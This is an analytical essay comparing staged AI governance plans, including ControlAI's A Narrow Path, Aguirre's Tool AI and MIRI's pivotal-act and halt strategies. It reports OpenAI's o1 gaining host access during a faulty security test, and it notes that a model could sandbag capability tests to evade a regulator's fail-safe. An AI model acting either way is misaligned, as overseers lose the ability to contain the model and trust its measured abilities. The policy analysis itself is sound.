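# Which comes first: safety, stability or flourishing? Staged plans for managing advanced AI

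## What a staged plan is and why the order matters

A staged plan for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) divides the work into stages, each with a goal to secure before the next stage begins. Philosophers, forecasters, campaign groups and AI companies have written such plans. They expect AI systems to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and they doubt that governments and developers can solve every problem at once. They disagree about the order of the stages. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, puts safety first, stability second and flourishing last, while the philosopher Toby Ord begins with what he calls existential security, a lasting state in which the total risk to humanity's future is very low. Other plans call for building very capable AI early and stopping just before using it.

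Safety, as the goal of a stage, means that no catastrophe comes from AI that humans cannot control. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, so a safety stage would leave a biased hiring tool or a chatbot's bad medical advice to ordinary regulation. Stability means institutions that keep safety in place despite rivalry, cheating and changes of government. A moratorium that rests on the goodwill of two presidents may provide safety for a few years, but either president's successor could drop it. Flourishing means a future that is very good, not just one in which humanity survives.

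The risks at issue are mostly existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition includes lost potential because people could survive and still be stuck in a poor state. Lock-in, which can be good or bad, is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Pursuing stability means deliberately locking in a little, so a plan that secures stability early runs some risk of locking in more than intended.

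Nearly every plan refers to two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly every intellectual task, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Authors draw these lines differently. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses "AGI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives the usual loose meaning of superintelligence as AI that can do approximately everything better than you can. A system that one author calls AGI may therefore count as superintelligence to another, so a ban on superintelligence may or may not cover it, depending on the definition used.

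Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Plans for slowing AI down often work by limiting compute.

### Exit conditions and three ways to arrange the stages

An exit condition is the test that must be met before one stage ends and the next begins. It differs from the stage's goal. A goal such as "no catastrophe from uncontrolled AI" is never finished, because people have to maintain it year after year, so the planner needs an observable substitute, such as a treaty in force with inspectors at work, a level of capability, a fixed number of years, or agreement among qualified experts. Any of these can fail. A date may arrive before the work is complete, developers may cross a capability level without noticing, and experts may never agree. The next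 stage starts too early if the condition is too weak, and a temporary halt becomes permanent if it is too strict.

The simplest arrangement is a strict sequence, in which nobody moves to the next goal until the current stage's exit condition is met. This rule is easier to enforce because everyone can see what is currently off limits. But work on each later goal cannot start until even the slowest piece of work before it is finished.

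Stages may also overlap, with work on a later goal starting before work on an earlier one ends. Sometimes this is planned, and sometimes the boundary is hard to see. In *The Checklist*, an older plan from inside an AI company, one phase begins as the company's best models start to have transformative effects but are not yet dramatically superhuman in most domains. That phase would "come on gradually and somewhat ambiguously", yet it might end abruptly as AI speeds up AI research. Developers would then have little time for a formal test at the end of the phase, because they could pass the boundary before anyone had studied the results.

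Another arrangement is to build the capability first and pause before using it. In the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the pause starts by default when AI systems reach a set threshold of general capability, and it ends when humans hand over to the AI systems. The threshold is the point at which a handover would be workable if the systems were also sufficiently aligned, so alignment remains to be settled during the pause. The pause uses most of the available lead time but should leave some for the AI systems to proceed safely after the handover. The advantage of this order is that highly capable systems can speed up the safety work. The drawback is that the dangerous systems already exist during the pause, so someone could steal them or end the pause early.

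All three arrangements concern the order in which people secure the goals, which can differ from the order in which they start work on them. A town may require its flood wall to be finished before a new school opens behind it, but train the teachers while the wall is being built. Treaties take years to negotiate, so a plan that secures stability second may need diplomats to start negotiating in the first month. A critic who objects that a plan "ignores" flourishing until the last stage has to show that nobody works on it before then, because the order of the goals alone does not establish this.

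### A worked example

Suppose safety work and flourishing work each take five years of everyone's effort. Until the safety work is finished, there is a 5% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends the project, and afterwards the chance is zero.

If safety comes first, humanity has to get through five dangerous years. With a 0.95 chance of escaping catastrophe in each year, the chance of getting through all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If flourishing comes first, the danger lasts for all ten years and the chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Both orders finish both pieces of work in year ten, so the difference of more than 17 percentage points comes entirely from the five extra years of danger.

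If the yearly risk is *r* and the flourishing work takes *F* years, putting flourishing first multiplies the chance of getting through by (1 − *r*)^*F*, however long the safety work takes. At a yearly risk of 1% instead of 5%, the chance is about 95% with safety first and 90% with flourishing first, and a planner could accept the lower chance for a good enough reason.

The comparison changes if society's values become fixed at the end of year five. Safety first still gives the better chance of survival, but work on flourishing then starts too late to shape those values. Flourishing first finishes that work just in time but leaves the danger in place for five more years. A compromise is to put a fifth of the effort into flourishing from the start. Safety then takes six and a quarter years instead of five, and people complete one year's worth of flourishing work by the end of year five.

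| Order of work | Years of danger | Chance of getting through | Flourishing work complete before values set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 5 | 77% | None |
| Safety first, with a fifth of the effort on flourishing | 6.25 | 73% | One year's worth out of five |
| Flourishing first | 10 | 60% | All |

The best row depends on how bad it would be to leave the values to chance. If a future with well-chosen values is worth 1, and a future in which humanity survives with unshaped values is worth *v*, then safety first is worth 0.95^5 × *v* and flourishing first is worth 0.95^10. Safety first is better if *v* is above 0.95^5, or about 0.77. If the unshaped future is half as good as the well-chosen one, flourishing first is better, at 0.60 compared with 0.39.

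That result assumes that the lock-in is certain. If it is only possible, the case for putting safety first is stronger. With *v* at one half, putting flourishing first is better only if the chance of lock-in in year five exceeds about 45%. A planner who wants to reverse the usual order therefore needs evidence about how likely the lock-in is and how bad it would be, and neither is easy to estimate.

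The example also favors safety by assuming that it lasts. If a 1% yearly risk remained after year five, the chance of getting through the following century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The original 77% would then fall to about 28%, which is the arithmetic argument for a stability stage.

The percentages don't include the harm done by waiting. Some people alive today will die before the benefits of a late stage arrive. On a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now, those losses can be a strong reason to avoid a long delay. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist later. Since there could be very many of them, this view usually favours a better chance of survival over an earlier start.

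The order therefore depends on which danger is urgent and which opportunity expires, so neither safety nor flourishing comes first by definition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues from urgency in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters.

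### How much time there may be

Forecasters differ by more than two decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports later dates. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful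 non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A superhuman researcher could exist inside one company for some time before any firm sells an affordable system that can do every office job competently and a panel agrees that this has happened. Definitions can't explain all twenty years, though, and the two groups also expect AI to progress at very different speeds.

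The fast forecast has moved sharply earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had changed little. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI, with richer data and a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own pace. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data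 from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply.

The slow forecast has weaknesses too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had badly underestimated progress and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The survey is also older than the November evidence. It would be unwise to build a plan around either date. Zvi, who puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it would fail if the crucial events came later.

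The fast forecast describes a world where nobody deliberately slows AI down, but many staged plans begin with a slowdown. The five years of safety work in the example would not fit between now and 2027. They could fit if the first stage slowed AI enough, so whether a slowdown is feasible is a central point of dispute.

### Five questions for every plan

Staged plans use different names for their phases and different definitions of the AI they are about. Five questions make them comparable.

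1. What comes first? The answer reveals which danger the authors consider most urgent, and the evidence for that urgency is the first thing to check.
2. What do the authors postpone? Some goals keep well and others expire, and postponement also has a cost for people who are alive now.
3. What ends each stage? An exit condition should be something that outsiders can verify, including rivals who would gain from disputing it.
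4. How long may a stage last? A time limit guards against a halt that never ends, but it may also close the stage before the work is complete.
5. Who decides? A company, a national government, an international body and a group of scientists would apply the same exit condition with different information and different interests, and some of them would profit from finding that it holds.

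## A Narrow Path: safety, then stability, then flourishing

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers by Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and director, and his co-authors. They assume that superintelligence would threaten human extinction if anyone built it now, and they ask how to prevent its development for at least 20 years. They want countries to agree on the measures, because a country that tried to impose them on others could start a war.

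The plan has three phases, none of which includes building superintelligence. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. In Phase 1, they create international institutions so that rivalry doesn't undo these measures. In Phase 2, scientists lay the foundations for transformative AI. ControlAI uses this term for AI that could automate most physical and mental work but would remain a tool under human control.

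Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He calls the number a forcing function because it makes planners check whether a set of measures would hold for that long, instead of settling for measures that help a little. He thinks the work could take less than 20 years if governments hurried, but governments are slow and plans overrun. ControlAI estimated in 2024 that superintelligence was three to 15 years away, so the ban would last beyond the end of that range.

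### What Phase 0 would ban

ControlAI sets four conditions for safety: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level.

The ban on AIs improving AIs protects all the other limits, since a system that can improve itself may soon outgrow any restriction. ControlAI confines this ban to "found systems", which developers grow through mathematical optimisation, as they do large language models, rather than write line by line. People could still improve AI themselves, Nvidia could still use AI to design chips, and a developer could still use AI to transcribe its meetings. But a company could not legally have GPT-4 contribute considerably to the development of GPT-5. Miotti admits that many cases fall in between and would leave them to the courts.

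He also acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers. If METR is right about how much AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic, the ban would disrupt a leading company's everyday work more than it would have when ControlAI drafted it, but by ControlAI's reasoning the ban would also be more urgent.

Miotti illustrates the danger of breakout with a test that OpenAI ran on its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI gave the model a computer security challenge that turned out to be faulty. The model gained high-level access to the machine that hosted the challenge, started a new environment there and solved the challenge in it. It never left the server, so people can dispute whether this counts as breaking out. Miotti would have outside inspectors settle such disputes, with the burden of proof on the company.

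An AI is unbounded if its developer can't show in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to meet a similar standard. Some already could. For example, a model trained only on cancer scans that can only output text will not be able to hack anything. A general system could also meet the standard if, for instance, its developer proved that it had learned no chemistry and so could not help make a chemical weapon. But Miotti observes that people still discover new abilities in a model a year after its release. A regulator who applied the standard strictly might have to withdraw many of today's general chatbots.

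The limit on general intelligence relies mainly on compute, because nobody can yet measure intelligence directly. ControlAI's brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, gives figures in FLOP, a count of basic arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s, the number of those operations per second.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
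| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Hardware tracking and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Compliance with the safety rules after any change; approval is automatic if capabilities don't rise significantly |

The four prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. A regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

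Miotti also wants to cap the total computing power of each data centre so that inspectors can calculate a breakout time, as they do for nuclear weapons. Here, it means the time a cheat would need to train a forbidden model. An owner who stays just below the compute licence threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need at least 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train a model above the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Smuggling in enough chips to multiply the centre's capacity by ten would cut the time to about four months, but inspectors would have a better chance of noticing.

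This protection weakens as algorithms improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in year 20 would achieve as much as a run of about 10^31 FLOP at the start. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an essay in favour of a ban, warns that within a few years superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training doesn't restrict this.

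ControlAI's fail-safe is to test AIs against human remote workers on the same tasks. Regulators would treat a model that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its training took. The idea is sensible, but it assumes the model performs as well as it can. A model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and a regulator relying on the test would miss the systems that most need attention.

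### Benefits that remain during the ban

A ban on superintelligence would leave most AI legal, and Miotti expects the permitted systems to transform society anyway. He told the Future of Life Institute that at current rates the vast majority of labour would be automated during the 20 years, and that work and education would look completely different within five to ten. His example of a very powerful AI limited to one domain is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Narrow AI could even help with safety, since systems similar to AlphaProof, which DeepMind built to prove mathematical statements, might prove that software behaves as intended.

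Under these rules, a hospital could use AI to read scans and a drug company could use it to model proteins, but neither could hand a whole research programme to a general agent unless the developer had first shown what that agent would be unable to do. Some benefits would therefore arrive on time, but those that depend on general, autonomous systems would arrive late or not at all.

Miotti's forecast about labour is hard to reconcile with the limits he proposes. An AI that outperforms remote workers in general would trigger the fail-safe, and he describes human-level general ability as "danger territory". Companies could still automate a lot of work with narrow systems, but they would have to build one for each kind of job, which is slower and more expensive than using one general system. It seems safer to say that a ban preserves a large part of AI's benefits than nearly all of them.

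Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Miotti accepts that a stronger AlphaFold could help a malicious user design a new pathogen. He claims only that humanity wouldn't lose control to such a system, so ordinary security and limits on access could deal with the remaining risks.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives more attention to what developers should build instead. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorts AI by whether it is autonomous, general and highly capable. He would keep the "gate" closed to systems that combine all three features at full strength, which covers both AGI and superintelligence. He calls what remains Tool AI. Some tools have only one of the features, such as an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous, or the Go-playing AlphaGo, which is highly capable. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would need careful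 management. Tool AI can still hurt people, but Aguirre likens it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

This scheme gives developers a clearer target than ControlAI's four conditions do. A company can ask which of the three features its product could do without, and a government can fund systems that lack one of them. But all three features are matters of degree. An office assistant becomes more useful as it becomes more autonomous, general and capable, so its developer has a commercial reason to move towards the forbidden combination in small steps.

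Aguirre therefore adds hard limits on compute and describes how a government could start imposing them. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. In this example, the United States first asks every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. It opens talks with other countries and tells them that it may lift its own pause if they don't take similar steps. Within about a year, it replaces the request with oversight and licensing.

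Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^25 FLOP above which ControlAI would require a licence. His first step needs no treaty, so a president could take it quickly. The threat to lift the pause gives other governments a reason to cooperate from the first day, but it also means that a single refusal could end the pause.

### Phase 1: institutions that keep countries in

If countries pass laws separately, a government that restricts its own companies while others race ahead will start to doubt that its restrictions are worth keeping. ControlAI's goal in Phase 1 is an international system that survives this pressure. It begins with non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous systems in as few hands as possible.

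Non-proliferation would restrict the release of open-weight models above a certain level of danger. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models and nobody can recall them. Some people oppose such restrictions because they fear surveillance and overreach. Miotti replies that spreading dangerous AI now would lead to more surveillance later, because governments would have to watch every household and not just a few large data centres.

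The International AI Safety Commission would do the monitoring. ControlAI models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. It would track how much compute each country holds, check that the safety conditions are in force and make sure that every member has a working licensing system. Members could also check on each other. Compute suits inspection because the chips come from a short supply chain and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Miotti would start with human inspectors and add chip-based verification when it is ready. Countries that broke the rules, or helped companies evade them, would face sanctions.

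A second body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would give countries a reason to join. It would be a joint laboratory similar to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Its researchers would work on more advanced AI than private companies may develop, under security as strict as a national defence programme's. GUARD would share the results with member countries once it had proven them safe. ControlAI also expects GUARD to reduce the temptation to race, because ambitious governments would have a legal way to pursue advanced AI.

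The interviewer asked what a country like Nigeria would gain by signing, since it might grow faster outside the agreement and GUARD might decide that its own best discoveries were too dangerous to hand over. Miotti conceded that much of the work would have military or criminal uses. Some results might go only to member governments, and others would stay inside the laboratory until researchers found a safe form of them. A country outside the leading group would therefore have to accept limits now in exchange for a vague promise of benefits that other people will choose later.

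Miotti cites the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention (which some states have violated) and the rapid bans on human cloning as evidence that states can cooperate on this scale. These cases show that governments sometimes give up a powerful technology. But the nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the weapons they already had, while ControlAI asks the leading AI powers to stop before they build the technology they are racing to develop. Companies had also invested far less in human cloning than they have in AI.

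### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

ControlAI wants researchers to develop a science of intelligence, starting with measurement, before anyone builds transformative AI. Miotti compares the study of intelligence today to the early study of temperature, before thermometers and theory, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and wrote down the difference. AI researchers have scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how models improve with more compute and data. Developers can use these to predict that a bigger model will be better, but not whether it will write software or persuade people at a given human level.

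The benchmarks of 2024 didn't fill the gap, because developers optimised their models for them and the scores mostly showed how one model compared with another. Miotti would measure AIs against people doing real jobs, so that a government could learn whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's work. With good measurements and a theory behind them, regulators could find the level at which intelligence becomes dangerous and set the legal limit some way below it, as engineers add a safety margin to a bridge.

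The next step is to specify what a system must never do and to prove that it won't. Programmers already do this for some military and nuclear software, at great cost. Miotti doesn't expect a complete proof for a whole AI system. Researchers could begin by proving properties of its core parts under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of compute and no internet access.

His interviewer objected that inventions usually come before theories. Engineers built steam engines, some failed, and the science followed. Miotti agrees that people can build AI this way, as they are doing now, but he argues that while survivors can learn from a factory explosion, an accident that affects all of humanity may leave nobody to learn from it. The designers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they could at least calculate the risk because they had a theory of nuclear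 physics.

The strength of this reply depends on whether weaker AI systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they do, researchers would learn a lot from trial and error with the weaker systems, and transformative AI would not have to wait for a mature theory. If dangerous behaviour appears only above some level of capability, experience with weaker systems won't reveal it.

After Phase 2 is complete, people would still have to decide how to live. Miotti's examples include which jobs and political offices should be reserved for humans, how to distribute the new wealth, and how to stop whoever controls the technology from becoming too powerful. He would leave most of these decisions to democratic deliberation, so ControlAI's version of flourishing consists mainly of scientific and engineering foundations.

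### Does each phase support the next?

ControlAI puts safety before stability because people who have lost control to a superintelligence can't build institutions. It puts stability before flourishing because, without stable institutions, a race would push developers to deploy transformative AI before the science was ready.

The link between safety and stability in A Narrow Path is weaker than its outline suggests. Phase 0 includes national laws and an international treaty, but the inspectors, sanctions and shared laboratory come only in Phase 1. For its first years, the planned 20-year ban would depend largely on countries policing themselves.

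Suppose, for illustration, that a ban without international enforcement has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. Its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the Phase 1 institutions are in place after five years and cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance rises to about 72%. If they take ten years, it is about 57%. Phase 0 therefore can't reach its goal unless diplomats start on Phase 1 almost immediately.

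Participants in a public sprint found a similar weakness. ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, held the sprint in June 2025 to look for flaws in the plan. Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined all six of its Phase 0 policies, according to the project page on Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about capabilities, an unfair licensing system and no preparation for rare, extreme events. He also thought states needed more incentives to sign. The reviewer singled out the lack of incentives to join the treaty "as formulated in Phase 0" and the danger of sandbagging.

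Giftson T proposed oversight that starts with chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. Even with these changes, he wrote, nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The entry is a short hackathon project, so its technical judgments deserve limited weight. The point about incentives is stronger because anyone can check it against the structure of the plan. The main reward for membership is GUARD, which a government deciding whether to sign in Phase 0 would have to take on trust.

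That reward also depends on work from Phase 2, because GUARD may share only what it has proven safe, and ControlAI leaves the science needed for such proofs until then. Early members might therefore wait many years for anything beyond fairly simple tools. Phase 0 has a similar problem, because regulators need a decent measure of general ability to run the remote-worker test. Miotti proposes that government AI safety institutes begin measuring now. The science therefore has to start in Phase 0, even though its main results are not due until Phase 2.

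The plan would be difficult to apply in China. ControlAI wants national regulators independent enough to shut down training runs and dissolve companies, and a one-party state is unlikely to tolerate one. Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth to their region. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. But independence may not be essential. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites in China together with agencies within Party-led ministries. A treaty that required competent regulators and outside verification would have a better chance there than one that required political independence.

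Incentives also change over time. While China can't make enough advanced chips of its own, access to foreign chips gives it a good reason to stay in an agreement. The United States already has less to lose by leaving because it makes its own, and 20 years is long enough for China to reach the same position.

### What ends Phase 0?

The 20-year figure doesn't work as an exit condition for the ban. Miotti's interviewer suggested that the ban should last as long as it takes to understand and align these systems, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed. He also thinks the work could finish sooner. Development could therefore be allowed before year 20 or remain banned after it, but a government that wanted to build superintelligence in year 21 could claim that its obligation had expired.

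ControlAI is clearer about when Phase 2 may begin. People must first have prevented rogue superintelligence and put a stable international system in place. Outsiders could verify that the Commission exists and that its inspectors are at work. They would find it much harder to judge whether the system is stable, since an agreement can look solid until the first serious crisis.

Other proposals make the end of a ban depend on what people know about safety. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that Miotti co-wrote, describes an earlier scheme that would restrict "godlike AI" until experts and policymakers were confident that people could develop and deploy it safely. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing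 it. Neither test specifies who counts as an expert or how much agreement is enough. But governments would at least know what they were waiting for, and ControlAI could add a similar test without changing the rest of its plan.

### Political feasibility

Critics have doubted from the start that governments would accept the plan. The blogger starship006 (2024), who welcomed the effort, argued within days that the safety conditions were fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. Even the essay in Persuasion, which supports a ban, calls an international agreement "a tall order" in the current political climate.

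Miotti argues that the alternatives to the plan are worse, not that it is likely to succeed, as its title suggests. If countries don't agree to hold back, he says, one of them will eventually try to stop the others by force, and the others include nuclear powers. He also rejects the complaint that a ban is authoritarian, arguing that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in a back garden and few people regard that as tyranny. The comparison supports the principle of a ban, but it doesn't show how much power regulators need to enforce one, or how they would give that power up.

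His argument about war is also incomplete. A country that feared losing the race might attack, but it might also sabotage its rival's data centres, steal the technology or accept second place. The argument does show that the drawbacks of a treaty should be compared with those of an uncontrolled race, not with a peaceful status quo.

ControlAI asks lawmakers for much less than the whole plan. Its brief covers a national regulator, the three licences and the prohibitions, but not the Commission or GUARD. A board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. ControlAI has adapted the text for Britain. In its American version, fees from the regulated companies could pay for the regulator, as they do at the Food and Drug Administration. Asking for less makes the first step easier for a parliament to take, but a country that took it alone would bear the burdens of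 Phase 0 without any assurance that its rivals would do the same.

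## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a limited first AI, then a global halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shares ControlAI's view that the danger from AI has to end before anyone settles what the long-run future should look like. It has held this view since at least 2017 but has changed its mind about how to end the danger. In 2017 it thought the most likely way was for a careful project to build a limited AI and use it to stop everyone else. It now wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence by treaty.

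### The 2017 strategy

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to the work its researchers could do at the time. It argued that people can say very little with confidence about what the best future looks like, so anyone who rushes to lock in one idea of it will probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to improve its judgment and solve the harder technical problems. As long as AGI threatens a catastrophe within decades, people will be making irreversible decisions under time pressure, so what MIRI calls the "acute risk period" has to end first.

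MIRI expected this to require a technology that nobody had yet, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that would be sufficient. Developers would use the AGI for a small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the acute risk. They would give it as few capabilities as possible, because every extra capability would make alignment harder. They would also need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and an account of which problem each part of the system was working on. MIRI didn't believe that any existing project met all of these conditions.

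Some readers took this for a plan to build AGI. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that MIRI was describing the most plausible path to success, and that its own research was meant only to help future developers choose designs they could align.

### Why start with a narrow goal?

Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, set out the reasoning on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows human orders, each limited in scope and in the effort needed to complete it. The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own.

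Suppose a task AI is told to cure cancer. Describing a safe way to do this is hard, since the AI must not kill the patients or cause other serious side effects, but it may be much easier than describing everything that people value. The task also has an end, after which the AI gains nothing by using more resources. The AI can check with its users before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for that task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. According to Arbital, choosing a task AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

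Keeping an AI limited is difficult because more power helps with almost any goal. Developers would have to suppress power-seeking throughout the system. Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that an ability in one domain often comes from general machinery, so an engineer can't simply leave that ability out.

In the comments on the task AI page, Paul Christiano doubted that the narrower goal would make the AI much safer. He argued that an AI that consulted a person about every medium-term decision would be hopelessly slow, so it might as well predict what the person would say. He also didn't see how it could follow an instruction to avoid harm without a good model of what its users consider harmful. With such a model, he thought, most of its mistakes would be ordinary ones, because it would be unlikely to predict that its users wanted to die.

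Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make a burrito with few side effects without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build. If Christiano is right, developers who can align a limited AI are already close to aligning an ambitious one, and have less reason to put a long stable period between the two.

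For the later, ambitious AI, Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would do what people alive now would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, wherever most of them would want the same thing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares this to helping a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside.

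Arbital recommends this goal for a project's second AI. It is too hard for the first because the mission never ends and even a phrase such as "know more" involves value judgments. But people could agree on the goal in advance, since those who disagree about what is right may still accept the same procedure for finding out. They could also set up checks now to hold later decision-makers to that procedure. These checks would be important because a task AI leaves its users in charge of something very powerful, and Arbital names the continuing temptation to misuse it as the obvious disadvantage of such an AI.

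### Critch's objection to a decisive act

Yudkowsky calls an action that would end the acute risk a "pivotal act". According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, he defined the term more broadly, to cover actions that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that a careless second project could do so even if the first one was safe. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) rejected the conclusion that the first project should shut down the others by force. He argued that the intention alone does harm, years before anyone can act on it. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to sabotage its rivals, and they will struggle to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with each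 other. The rivals will hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and safety, and race harder. If the company gets AGI first, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

Critch also argued that a company need not act alone. It will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology. He accepted that humanity should have the means to shut down runaway AI, but he didn't want AGI developers to prepare them.

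Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many institutions could achieve the same result by each doing part of the work. His example was an "AI immune system", in which states and companies would help build a more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the idea sounded less frightening only because it was vague, since Critch hadn't explained who would monitor every computer or what would happen to countries that refused. Yudkowsky said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such measures are.

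One commenter on Critch's first post attributed the disagreement to different expectations of governments. In this commenter's view, people who favour pivotal acts expect that governments will not take the danger seriously, and they do not consider "humanity should do X" a plan. Another commenter said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa.

Both arguments hold up fairly well. Critch is right that a secret plan for sabotage gives rivals a reason to race, and a public treaty with the same aim would give them much less of one. Yudkowsky is also right that anything able to stop every dangerous project in the world will involve intrusive monitoring and, in the last resort, force. In its later proposal, MIRI accepts both points by giving governments the job of stopping these projects and stating openly what they would have to do.

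### The turn to governments

MIRI began to focus on policy and public communication in 2023. It explained that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers much more willing to discuss extinction, so regulation that would forestall unaligned, smarter-than-human AI now seemed more likely. It also did not think developers would solve alignment in time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the institute's research agenda of May 2025, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the scenario Barnett and Scher prefer, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They later use it to impose a halt that lasts until the field has good reason to believe development can continue without risking catastrophe.

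| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

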